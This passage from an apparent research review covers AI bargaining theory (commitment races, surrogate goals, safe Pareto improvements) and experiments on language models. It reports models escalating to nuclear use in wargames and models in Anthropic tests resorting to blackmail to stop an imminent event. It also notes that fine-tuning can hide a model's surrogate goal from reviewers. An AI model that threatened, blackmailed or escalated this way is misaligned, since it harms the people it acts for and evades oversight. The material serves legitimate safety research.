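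An observer can inspect a device to verify that it will retaliate after any refusal. A promise not to treat a counterpart's joining an SPI as a reason to demand more from it is harder to verify, since the observer has to know what the AI would have demanded if the counterpart hadn't joined. Threats might therefore become credible before the cooperative commitments that could contain them. This is a reason to favour research on conditional cooperation over general research on making commitments credible. DiGiovanni's agenda has the similar aim of "differential progress on cooperative commitments".

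The survey's other suggestions could help with this. Several AI systems might jointly build an arbitrator, much more capable than any of them, that checks whether a party's stated intentions are genuine. Or two parties that can't read each other might rely on a third that both trust. Either kind of intermediary could vouch for agreements and refuse to vouch for ultimatums, although this would be difficult when threats and offers are hard to tell apart. The arbitrator would also be expensive, but the survey suggests that AI systems might need it only until they have made most of the valuable commitments.

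Keeping quiet about commitment races would probably achieve little. Anyone who knows the rules of Chicken can work out why throwing away the steering wheel helps, and Schelling discussed similar tactics long before modern AI. Conditional commitments and the many conflicting definitions of fairness are less obvious. Kokotajlo's warring systems both knew enough to commit early, but not enough to realise that other reasonable agents might define bullying differently. DiGiovanni points out that AI systems could be powerful enough to enter high-stakes disputes before they are good at bargaining. More knowledge would help such systems, provided they acquire it before they commit.

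Advising AI systems to wait is also risky, because if SPIs are harder to agree on once one side has moved, an AI that waits too long could lose the chance to agree on one. Nobody has measured how learning about commitment races changes AI systems' willingness to commit, so the size of the attention effect is unknown. The argument about tools is stronger because it depends on what the tools make possible rather than on how readers react.

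### Whether a better decision theory removes the need to race

Some researchers think sufficiently rational agents would have no reason to race. Their argument relies on updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned the facts of its situation.

In a standard thought experiment, someone tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, you get $1,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying looks like a waste of $100, but an updateless agent pays because a policy of paying was worth $450 on average before the toss.

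In bargaining, an updateless agent can therefore look at Bob's demand without having to give in to it. It chooses the response it would have wanted to adopt before it knew what Bob had done. If giving in would have encouraged Bob to make the demand, the agent refuses as if it had committed to refusing long ago, so it gains nothing by hurrying to make a formal commitment.

However, Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni both regard becoming updateless as itself a commitment. Kokotajlo argues that agents would have strong incentives to do it as early as possible, so they would race to become updateless first. An agent also has to convince others that it is updateless, which is no easier than convincing them of anything else about its code.

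The problem is deeper when two updateless agents meet, because neither lets the other's demand influence its own. Each chooses according to what it believed about the other at the outset, like a blindfolded driver in a game of chicken. If both believed that the other would probably swerve, they crash. DiGiovanni notes that nothing guarantees that they start with the same beliefs, and two agents with the same decision theory can still differ in how they model a dispute or which evidence they notice.

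*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) addresses part of this problem with a refinement for agents that committed to a policy before they had thought of some important possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of the possibility, it revises its original beliefs to include it and works out again what it should have committed to. One of Kokotajlo's warring systems could use this method if it had never heard of the other's bargaining solution. According to DiGiovanni, that kind of mistake is avoidable, but open-mindedness doesn't help agents that know about each other's solutions and each prefer their own.

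DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because extreme demands are risky and more counterparts would accept fair ones. But he thinks some people are too confident that the problem is solved, since different AI systems might weigh those risks differently.

### Offers that leave a counterpart little to lose

An agent that avoids racing can still make a commitment that others exploit. DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation method uses a fallback offer to guarantee each side at least its payoff from the worst efficient outcome. The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the method makes this offer to any counterpart that uses the same kind of renegotiation, even one that became more aggressive because of the offer.

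Suppose A and B dispute a resource worth 100, and a war would leave each with −50. The worst efficient outcome for B is that A takes everything without a fight, which is worth 0 to B. A therefore offers a fallback worth 0 to each side. In the renegotiation, B can accept an equal split or hold out for 80, and it believes there is a 70% chance that A would agree to 80.

| A's fallback offer | B accepts 50 | B holds out for 80 |
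|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 41 |
| Unconditional | 50 | 56 |
| Only if B hasn't become more aggressive | 50 | 41 |

Without a fallback, B expects 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 50 = 41 from holding out, which is less than the 50 it gets from an equal split, so it accepts the split. With the unconditional fallback, B loses nothing when A refuses, so it expects 56 from holding out and does so. If B is right about how likely A is to give in, A's average payoff drops from 50 to 14.

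A could fix this by making the offer conditional. A's program could run B's program against two versions of itself, one with the fallback and one without, and withdraw the offer if B asks for more when the fallback is there. DiGiovanni thinks something like this will work, but he hasn't yet confirmed it formally. Like the original method, this fix requires that A can read B's program.

The conditional offer can't help if the counterpart doesn't look at the details. DiGiovanni credits Finnveden and James Faville with observing that agents may prefer crude information about each other. If an agent studies your program closely and adapts to it, you gain a way to influence its behaviour. To avoid this, the agent might check only whether you use SPIs at all, and demand more if you do.

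An earlier example shows the harm this could do. The agent did best by demanding 50, which nine in ten counterparts accepted, for an average of 45. Only seven in ten accepted 60. Now suppose the agent refuses to use SPIs and believes that people who use them give in more easily, so that eight in ten would accept 60. It then expects an average of 48 from demanding 60, so it demands 60 from SPI users only. If SPI users are no more likely to give in than anyone else, their rate of real conflict with this agent rises from 10% to 30%. The agent's average from them also falls, from 45 to 42, but it may be slow to notice.

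SPI research could do harm even if every SPI works as intended, because a reputation for using SPIs could become a reputation for weakness. Users could counter this by showing that they refuse unreasonable demands as often as everyone else, but each refusal is another failed negotiation.

### Surrogate goals that threateners ignore

A threatener who doesn't believe the target's surrogate goal is genuine will ignore it, which leaves the target no worse off than before. But a threatener might also believe the goal is genuine and ignore it on purpose, to get better terms.

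In the example of the business owner and the rival, threatening to burn $95 was worth $143 to the rival, only $3 more than threatening negative advertising. This small difference kept the surrogate goal from encouraging threats, but it also means the rival gives up little by sticking to advertising.

The rival could announce that it will keep threatening the owner's reputation until the agent takes a threat to burn only $30 as seriously as a threat to the owner's reputation. A threat on those terms would be worth $182 to the rival. Holding out would cost the rival $3 per threat, and success would bring it an extra $39 on each later threat. The owner badly wants to avoid real smear campaigns and may be tempted to agree.

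If the owner keeps the original terms, the rival may eventually switch, but until then the surrogate goal protects nobody. The agent could put pressure on the rival by conceding to advertising threats only 30% of the time instead of 40%. Such a threat would then be worth $80, so ignoring the surrogate would cost the rival $63. But a rival that persisted would carry out its smear campaign after 70% of threats instead of 60%. The owner has to choose between a surrogate goal that the rival loses little by ignoring and a firmer policy that causes more harm if the rival ignores the goal.

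This problem comes from the same low discount that makes surrogate goals look safe. It would matter less if the rival saved more than $3 by switching, for instance because the advertising carried legal risks that burning money did not.

### Refusing every threat or accepting some

An agent can avoid rewarding threats by never giving in to them. Once threateners know this, they have nothing to gain from threatening it. The policy fails when threateners don't find out in time, have already committed to carrying out the threat, or want to carry it out for other reasons.

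In the earlier example, targets refused one threat in five and threateners carried out the threat after one refusal in ten, so two of every 100 threats were carried out. If targets refuse every threat and threateners still follow through one time in ten, deterrence has to bring the number of threats below 20 before fewer than two are carried out. The remaining threateners may be unusually determined, since those who were bluffing or calculating have the most reason to stop. If half of them carry out their threats, deterrence has to prevent more than 96 of the original 100.

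A milder policy is to accept some unfair demands, but rarely enough that the other side has no incentive to make them. DiGiovanni calls a version of this the Fair Policy and says people often propose it as the answer to commitment races.

Suppose you and another party are splitting a pie worth 100, you consider 50 fair, and a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. If they demand 60, you accept with probability just under 5/6 (about 83%). At exactly 5/6, they would average 5/6 × 60 = 50, the same as from a fair demand. At 82%, they average 49.2, so they would have done better to ask for 50. In general, you accept a demand d above 50 with probability just under 50/d.

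| Demand | Highest chance of accepting | Chance of refusing | Your average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| 60 | 83% | 17% | 33 |
| 70 | 71% | 29% | 21 |
| 80 | 63% | 38% | 13 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If you refuse unfair demands only some of the time, you will fight someone who has already locked in a demand for 60 about one time in six. If you refused every unfair demand, you would fight them every time. The milder policy therefore greatly reduces the damage from commitments you were too late to prevent.

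Its weakness is that it punishes unfair demands only slightly. If you and most others accept a demand for 60 with probability 82%, but more than about 7% of people always accept it, demanding 60 from everybody becomes profitable. If a fifth of people always accept, the others have to lower their acceptance rate to about 79% to deter the demand. The discussion under Yudkowsky (2013), *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, raises the same issue and concludes that the penalty for unfairness has to be steep enough to allow for some exploitable agents.

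The policy is also less mild toward threats, where the fair concession is nothing. The rival in the advertising example gains $500 if the agent gives in and loses $100 if it carries out the threat. To make the threat unprofitable, the agent has to give in less than one time in six, so it would refuse more than 83% of threats, which is close to refusing them all. The less a threatener loses by carrying out a threat, relative to what it demands, the closer the policy gets to refusing every threat.

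### When the parties disagree about what is fair

Probabilistic acceptance works well against someone who is trying to exploit you, but it also makes deals fail when the two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose A thinks that each side should get 50, B thinks that B deserves 60, and each demands only what it thinks is fair. If B demands 60, A sees an attempt at exploitation and refuses about one time in six. If A demands 50, B thinks that A deserves only 40, so B accepts with probability just under 40/50 and refuses about one time in five.

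The problem gets worse when both sides favour themselves. In the next table, one side demands exactly the share it considers fair for itself, and the other side thinks it deserves an equally large share.

| Share each side thinks it deserves | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0% |
| 55 | 18% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 70 | 57% |

Such losses might be tolerable over many small disputes. But even an 18% risk is terrible in a single dispute where conflict would be catastrophic, and a disagreement of only a few points creates that risk.

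Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal replaces the risk of conflict with a certain but smaller loss. You may accept an unfair deal as long as the other side also gets less than it would from a deal you consider fair. In his example, fighting would give each side 8, and you think a fair deal would give each side 12. The other side thinks 11 for you and 13 for itself would be fair. You refuse that, because accepting would reward people for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. But you can accept 10 for yourself and 11 for the other side, because it gains nothing from its idea of fairness when it could have got 12 by agreeing with yours.

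Each side prepares a list of such deals, starting with the one it considers fair and getting gradually worse for both. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the lists should meet at a deal that is better for both than open conflict. Commenters on the post discussed a variant that gives each side what the other thinks it deserves, which would be 11 for you and 12 for the other side. This wastes less, but a spiteful agent could lower what it awards the other side without losing anything itself.

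Yudkowsky's method has the same problem as SPIs, because it makes disagreement less harmful. DiGiovanni describes an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly would normally back down, and doesn't mind conflict very much. It worries that Friendly will demand more if both know the method will save them from the worst outcome, so it declines to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if Clippy had declined.

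DiGiovanni also questions whether others will respond to these policies as their supporters hope. The Fair Policy deters unfair demands only if the other side observes it and adapts. But someone who follows the policy refuses to adapt to the other side's demands, for fear of exploitation, and the other side may reason the same way. An agent that considers 60 its fair share could punish everyone who offers less and expect them to adapt. Each side would then think the other should give way.

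SPIs could make these refusals less dangerous by replacing the resulting conflicts with something milder, but A would then have to refuse more often. If a mock conflict gives B 30 instead of nothing, A has to refuse a demand for 60 one time in three to make it unprofitable, twice as often as without the SPI. The extra refusals do little damage if B really uses the SPI. But if A refuses just as often when counterparts don't use it, A will get into twice as many real conflicts over such demands as it needs to.

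## Whether language models can be given surrogate goals

A surrogate goal deflects threats only if the agent gives in to harmless threats about as often as it gives in to real ones. In the first experiment on surrogate goals, published in April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this. They gave the models the money-burning goal from the example of the business owner and the rival.

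### Three threats for every scenario

The researchers had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, then checked them by hand and corrected most of them. In one, David owns a restaurant, and a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants him to buy an expensive listing in its business directory. Each scenario comes with three alternative threats:

- **Default threat:** ScamCo will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant.
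- **Surrogate threat:** ScamCo will burn as much of its own money as the rumours would have cost it.
- **Pointless threat:** ScamCo will spend money on something that neither side cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

The model has to recommend either giving in or refusing. The researchers asked it about each threat 20 times and used the share of "give in" answers as its concession rate.

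The study includes the pointless threat because a model can pass the main test without having a surrogate goal. A model that always gives in, or never does, treats default and surrogate threats alike. Both tendencies appeared in early trials, so the researchers told the models always to give in to severe and credible threats and never to give in to silly ones. The study's concession rates partly reflect those instructions, so they are a poor guide to how the models would bargain without them.

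### Four ways to add the goal

The simplest method is to prompt the model with an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to adopt a specific one, and examples of what does and doesn't count as a surrogate threat.

Another method splits the work into three steps, each in a separate conversation with the model:

1. Detect whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
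2. If it does, rewrite the text so that the threatener makes an ordinary threat at the same cost.
3. Decide how to respond to the rewritten text.

The model that makes the decision never receives the surrogate threat. If it did, it might refuse more often because burning money can't hurt the user. Withholding the surrogate threat also limits the moral hazard discussed earlier, because the model has no information about the reduced harm that could make it tougher. But whoever chooses the model, like the parliaments in the Demand Game, knows the harm is lower and could pick a tougher one.

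In a variant of the three-step method, the researchers fine-tuned the translator, meaning that they trained it further on examples of the task. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats directly. They recorded responses to default threats and trained GPT-3.5 to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threats, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 did better when trained on its own responses than on those of the more capable GPT-4.

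Those recorded responses never mention surrogate goals. The fine-tuned model therefore learns to answer a threat to burn money with reasoning written for a different threat. Anyone who checked that reasoning for a surrogate goal might find no sign of one.

### How closely the responses matched

For each scenario, the researchers compared the model's concession rate for the surrogate threat with its original rate for the default threat. They squared the difference and averaged the results over all scenarios. They also had to correct for chance, because even if a model's probability of giving in stays at 40%, two batches of 20 answers will typically differ by about 15 percentage points.

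| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Change in behaviour outside threats |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10 points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also barely changed responses to default threats, and neither made models more willing to give in to pointless threats. The simple prompt noticeably changed responses to default threats, and its effect on pointless threats varied from model to model.

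The narrow gap between fine-tuning and the three-step method is hard to interpret because the comparison is mostly between different underlying models. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. With that model, the three-step method produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because GPT-3.5 refused to do many of the translations.

The study leaves out scenarios in which a model kept refusing to answer. In a real dispute, a threatener would probably treat silence as a refusal to concede. If an agent gave in 40% of the time in the 55 usable scenarios and never in the others, surrogate threats would succeed only about 22% of the time. A threatener who noticed this would go back to default threats.

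Even small errors matter when a surrogate goal relies on a small discount. In the earlier example, a rival preferred burning $95 to spending $100 on negative advertising because the agent gave in to both threats 40% of the time. If the agent gave in to the burning threat half a percentage point less often, the rival would no longer prefer it. If the agent gave in to that threat 37% of the time, the rival would choose it only if it meant burning less than about $71.

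For comparison, Oesterheld and colleagues note that a mean squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 3 points. An error that small would be impressive for a language model, but it would still require a discount of nearly 30%.

Squaring the differences also removes their direction, which matters because an agent that gives in to surrogate threats too rarely won't deflect many threats, and one that gives in too often rewards people for making them. Averaging can hide large errors too. A mean squared difference of 0.001 could come from no error in 19 scenarios out of 20 and an error of 14 percentage points in the other. A threatener who found the wording that produced that error could use it every time. If the agent gave in 54% of the time, a threat to burn $95 would be worth $226 to the rival, compared with $140 for the original advertising threat.

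### Side effects

To test whether the goal affected the model's behaviour when nobody was making a threat, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning. Some were deliberately confusing, such as one in which a bush fire was "threatening" a house with money inside.

The three-step method changed the models' choices least, by about 1–5 points depending on the model. This is expected because the model receives the original text whenever the detection step classifies it as harmless, so errors come only from false alarms. The fine-tuned models shifted by about 9 points, but the researchers also gave them the simple prompt in this test, which may have caused some of the change. The researchers think the shift of more than 10 points under the simple prompt without written reasoning would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

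The researchers also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the scores. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much lower, apparently because it refused more questions, but did not have this effect on GPT-4.

In a final test, the researchers looked for changes in the models' broader attitudes, such as their agreement with statements typical of a psychopath or of someone who wants power. They found little change, but the evidence is limited. They drew 100 statements for each of 22 attitudes and kept only those that every combination of model and method had answered. That left 197 of the 2,200, of which 45 were about deferring to experts, five were about wanting powerful positions and none were about wanting wealth.

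### Models that give in to pointless threats

In the early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to default ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from ordinary text. If a character in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, the other character probably has some reason to fear it. A model trained on such text might therefore predict that the threat will work.

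Such a model would be easy to exploit, because someone could get concessions from it without the power to hurt anyone, or even any money to burn. If an agent gave in 40% of the time to a threat that cost nothing to carry out, a rival who wants the $500 market could expect to gain $200 by making that threat. The rival could expect only $140 from threatening a smear campaign, and people who couldn't afford a smear campaign could make the free threat too. These threats would be common and profitable, though they would do no direct harm when the agent refused.

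Clear instructions largely fixed the problem in the study, but a surrogate goal makes them harder to follow because the model has to take one apparently pointless threat seriously while ignoring all the others. The study's standard instructions give a threat to waste one's own resources on useless actions as an example of what to ignore, which nearly describes the surrogate threat. With the simple prompt, the model sees both this example and an instruction to take threats to burn money seriously, and that conflict may be one reason the prompt worked badly.

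Some models also took "burning money" figuratively, to mean wasting it, so they gave in to pointless threats. The researchers reworded the prompt to specify setting banknotes on fire. A determined threatener could look for similar misunderstandings.

### Threats that the threatener could not have made

The three-step method has a further weakness that the scenarios don't test. ScamCo could spread rumours about David's restaurant, and the text gives a rough cost for this, so the translator has a realistic threat to substitute for the burning money. But if a stranger with no way of harming David threatens to burn $10,000, the translation prompt still calls for a "more intuitive threat" at the same cost, without requiring the translator to check whether the stranger could carry it out. The translator might invent a $10,000 smear campaign, and the agent might give in to it.

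Anyone with enough cash could then put the same pressure on David as someone with the means to ruin him, which would create new threateners even if the agent matched its responses perfectly. A better translator would first estimate what this particular threatener could credibly have done, but that requires knowledge of the threatener, who would have good reason to exaggerate.

Matching the threats by money also leaves out moral and social costs, so it could attract threateners like the rival described earlier, who has a reputation to lose. The researchers classified carrying out the default threat as immoral in 69 of the 101 scenarios.

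### An experiment with a live threatener

The threats in the study are fixed pieces of text with no threatener behind them, so the results can't show whether surrogate goals make threats more frequent, draw them away from the original goal or help them succeed. The study also can't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal. With the three-step method, a threatener's belief would depend on knowing that the agent's operator was running the extra steps and wouldn't switch them off during a dispute.

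The models are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently. *CoopEval*, a benchmark for cooperation between AI agents, found that recent models consistently defect in one-off games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Better models might follow the simple prompt more accurately, or they might more readily infer that burnt money doesn't harm their user.

Each scenario also ends after a single choice between giving in and refusing. In a real dispute, David could answer the rumours with his own publicity campaign, but there is no obvious equivalent response to burning money. A default threat might also draw in a third party that the surrogate threat would not. For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

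One could build an experiment on that suggestion, with a second model playing the rival. In each game, the rival could threaten negative advertising, threaten to burn money or make no threat. Only some targets would have a surrogate goal. Some rivals could inspect the target's code, while others would have to rely on what the target told them, and some would be penalized if caught making a nasty threat. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, which tested how models acting as managers treat another model that refuses a task, offers a possible starting point for the rival's role.

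To judge the result, the experiment would have to measure how much rivals extracted, how many threats they made, which goal they targeted and how many harmful threats they carried out. The amount extracted would not be enough by itself, because in the earlier example with two rivals, a cheap surrogate goal doubled the number of concessions but ended the smear campaigns. If the same rivals then faced targets without surrogate goals, the experiment would also show whether success had taught them to threaten more.

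Such an experiment need not be large. It would need about 1,600 independent games for each type of target to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 55% in the share of games with a threat. The 2026 study was designed to collect 2,020 answers per type of threat for each model and method. An experiment in which rivals learn over many rounds would need more games.

### Commitments that rule out SPIs

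A model could follow a surrogate goal perfectly and still give advice that prevents anyone from using one. DiGiovanni plans to look for cases in which models recommend commitments incompatible with SPIs, including when a user asks for such a commitment. Other tests would check whether models understand what an SPI is, suggest one when it would clearly help, and look for relevant information before making a high-stakes decision. He wants to begin with ordinary conversations and work up to simulated diplomacy and negotiations between AI agents.

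A commitment can rule out SPIs without looking aggressive. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and expects this to add little risk. But the AI would have to judge for itself whether a change qualified and whether humans were out of reach, and a mistake about either could weaken an important safeguard.

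Testing has begun. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its researchers have posted a brief report on initial work and are building a benchmark for reasoning about SPIs, though a staff shortage has slowed them. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) gives collaborators a workflow and a rough account of which behaviours are unambiguously bad.

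In April 2026, DiGiovanni's impression was that models were mostly bad at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. He expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how much we can learn about future models from today's. A model's advice in a conversation may also differ from what it would do as a negotiator with the power to bind its owner.

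## How language models threaten and escalate

Whether bargaining research makes conflict worse depends partly on how AI systems would behave without it. Most of the evidence comes from simulated crises, in which researchers ask language models to play or advise national leaders.

### Eight simulated nations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that others have since built on. In it, one language model at a time played eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to as much as 60 for nuclear escalation. The table shows the average scores in the scenario with a neutral start.

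| Model | Day 1 | Day 8 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 4.9 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2 | 22.2 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4-Base | 10.8 | 26.5 | 26.5 |

Every model began with a positive score, although no invasion or cyberattack had started the crisis. GPT-4-Base was the only model without training on human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. But GPT-3.5 had that training and still ended with almost the same score as GPT-4-Base, so the training doesn't guarantee restraint.

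Averages on this scale are hard to interpret because one nuclear attack offsets thirty peace initiatives. A high average could come from steady hostility or from a few sudden leaps. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reused the design, describes the escalations as sudden and without a predictable pattern.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

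*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a simulation called Project Kahn. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

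Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side also used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for military targets. The exception was a game where GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports the 95% figure for threats, but Payne reports the same figure for tactical use.

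| Share of each model's games | Used a tactical weapon | At least threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 twice chose a less extreme action that became all-out war under a rule that randomly makes some nuclear actions more drastic to simulate accidents.

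None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing badly. Their mildest choice, returning their forces to where they had started, made up about 7% of their actions.

### Whether the threats worked

Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. After actual nuclear use, the rate was 14% by one of his counts and 18% by another.

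He concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The count of conditional threats supports only the weaker claim that compliance was rare, because the other 73% includes opponents who carried on as before. Opponents might also have de-escalated just as rarely without a threat.

The overall result mostly shows how opponents responded to GPT-5.2, which made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them. But Claude's threats were hardly more effective, even though its actions matched them more closely. Opponents de-escalated after 29% of its 34 threats.

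Research on commitment could make threats easier to believe, and Payne argues that credibility sometimes sped up conflict. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, and they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the two sides also found each other credible, but the game never went beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game of each model against itself, the difference between the models could easily explain the result.

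### Rules, deadlines and roles

The scoring rules encouraged escalation. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game, so a side that made concessions would usually lose territory. A threat to destroy cities also gained its full amount of territory only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models didn't see the numbers behind the options, but they saw the balance of territory change from turn to turn. Their refusal to concede may therefore reflect the game's rules as much as their own tendencies.

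Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior a great deal. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. In one game, the side that held more territory on turn 15 would win a set of mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, used a nuclear weapon and won.

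The deadline games also had more alarming stories. In one, the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and in another, a model's defeat would destroy its political system. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran a cleaner test with a much simpler game. Two agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. Each agent's best outcome is to attack a peaceful opponent, but both prefer peace to attacking each other. Every game lasted at most ten periods. War broke out in 65% of games when the agents didn't know about this limit, and in all of them when they did. In the last period, neither agent has any future peace to protect, so each expects the other to attack. That gives both a reason to attack one period earlier,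 and the same reasoning applies to every period back to the first.

The models may also have behaved as they did because they were role-playing. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and Gemini, playing a leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive habits when they swapped sides. GPT-5.2, for instance, never presented unpredictability as a strategy. This suggests the instructions don't explain the differences between models, though they could still have made all of them more aggressive.

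### One model, three experiments

Other experiments with GPT-5.2 produced completely different rates of nuclear use.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for a single recommendation in each of 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. It varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers about escalation recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these recommended threats rather than use, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

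Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game where a nuclear launch was certain to win. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round against an opponent that couldn't retaliate, and the instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics.

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, no stated way to win | Under 2% of answers |
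| Payne | Long crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Final move, no retaliation possible | 100% of answers in English |

These percentages don't measure quite the same thing, since a model has many chances to use a weapon during a game but only one when it answers a question. But the gap is far too wide for that to fully explain it. GPT-5.2 has no fixed rate of escalation that would apply to a new kind of dispute.

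Small changes in wording can matter as much as the situation. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time when it was already winning comfortably. When Touchent added an instruction to do all its analysis in English, which was already the language of the prompt, the rate rose to 93%. When the added instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

A language model can give different answers to the same question. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference needn't be bias, because some countries' real policies rely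 more on nuclear threats.

### What a fixed menu leaves out

Most of these experiments have the model choose from a list of actions, which makes results easy to count but can hide conditional offers, the behaviour that bargaining researchers care about most. Jensen and colleagues checked this by repeating some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. In the arms control questions, which originally offered only cooperation or refusal, 14 of 24 answers rejected both and proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A benchmark without the extra option would have recorded each of these offers as either cooperation or refusal.

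Few studies compare language models with people. Jensen and colleagues report that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in an earlier US-China wargame without nuclear options. Their own benchmark has no human answers because, they explain, experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a large and varied group.

These simulations also differ from the way people use models. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is handing missile silos over to a chatbot, but that models already advise human strategists. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and bargaining. Asking a model for a single recommendation is a more realistic test of this advisory role than a 40-turn game between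 two models.

An AI agent negotiating for a company would be in a different position again, because it could write its own offers, ask its owner for instructions or look for more information, and its owner could be sued. Models also behave differently once a company gives them its own instructions, documents and tools, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each finished system separately.

Models can also make threats outside wargames. Anthropic ran tests in 2025 in which models could use blackmail to prevent an imminent event. According to its account, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do harm of this general kind, though Anthropic then knew of no such case outside tests.

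### Agents that talk or read each other's code

Chupilkin also found that the share of games that ended in war fell from 65% to 42.5% when the two agents could send each other public messages. The messages weren't binding, so an agent could promise peace and attack anyway.

The content of the messages probably didn't make the difference, because agents could read them only from the second period on and almost all the wars began in the first. Apparently, knowing that they would be able to talk was enough to make some agents hold back. Adding a third agent, by contrast, raised the share of wars to 81%.

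Reading another agent's code could be more informative than talking to it, since code can show what the agent will actually do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such code in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. The best models could tell in more than 85% of cases whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner.

They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other over ten rounds. Before writing a new program, each agent could read its opponent's program from the previous round. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without exploiting or deceiving anyone, and some to deceive when it helped.

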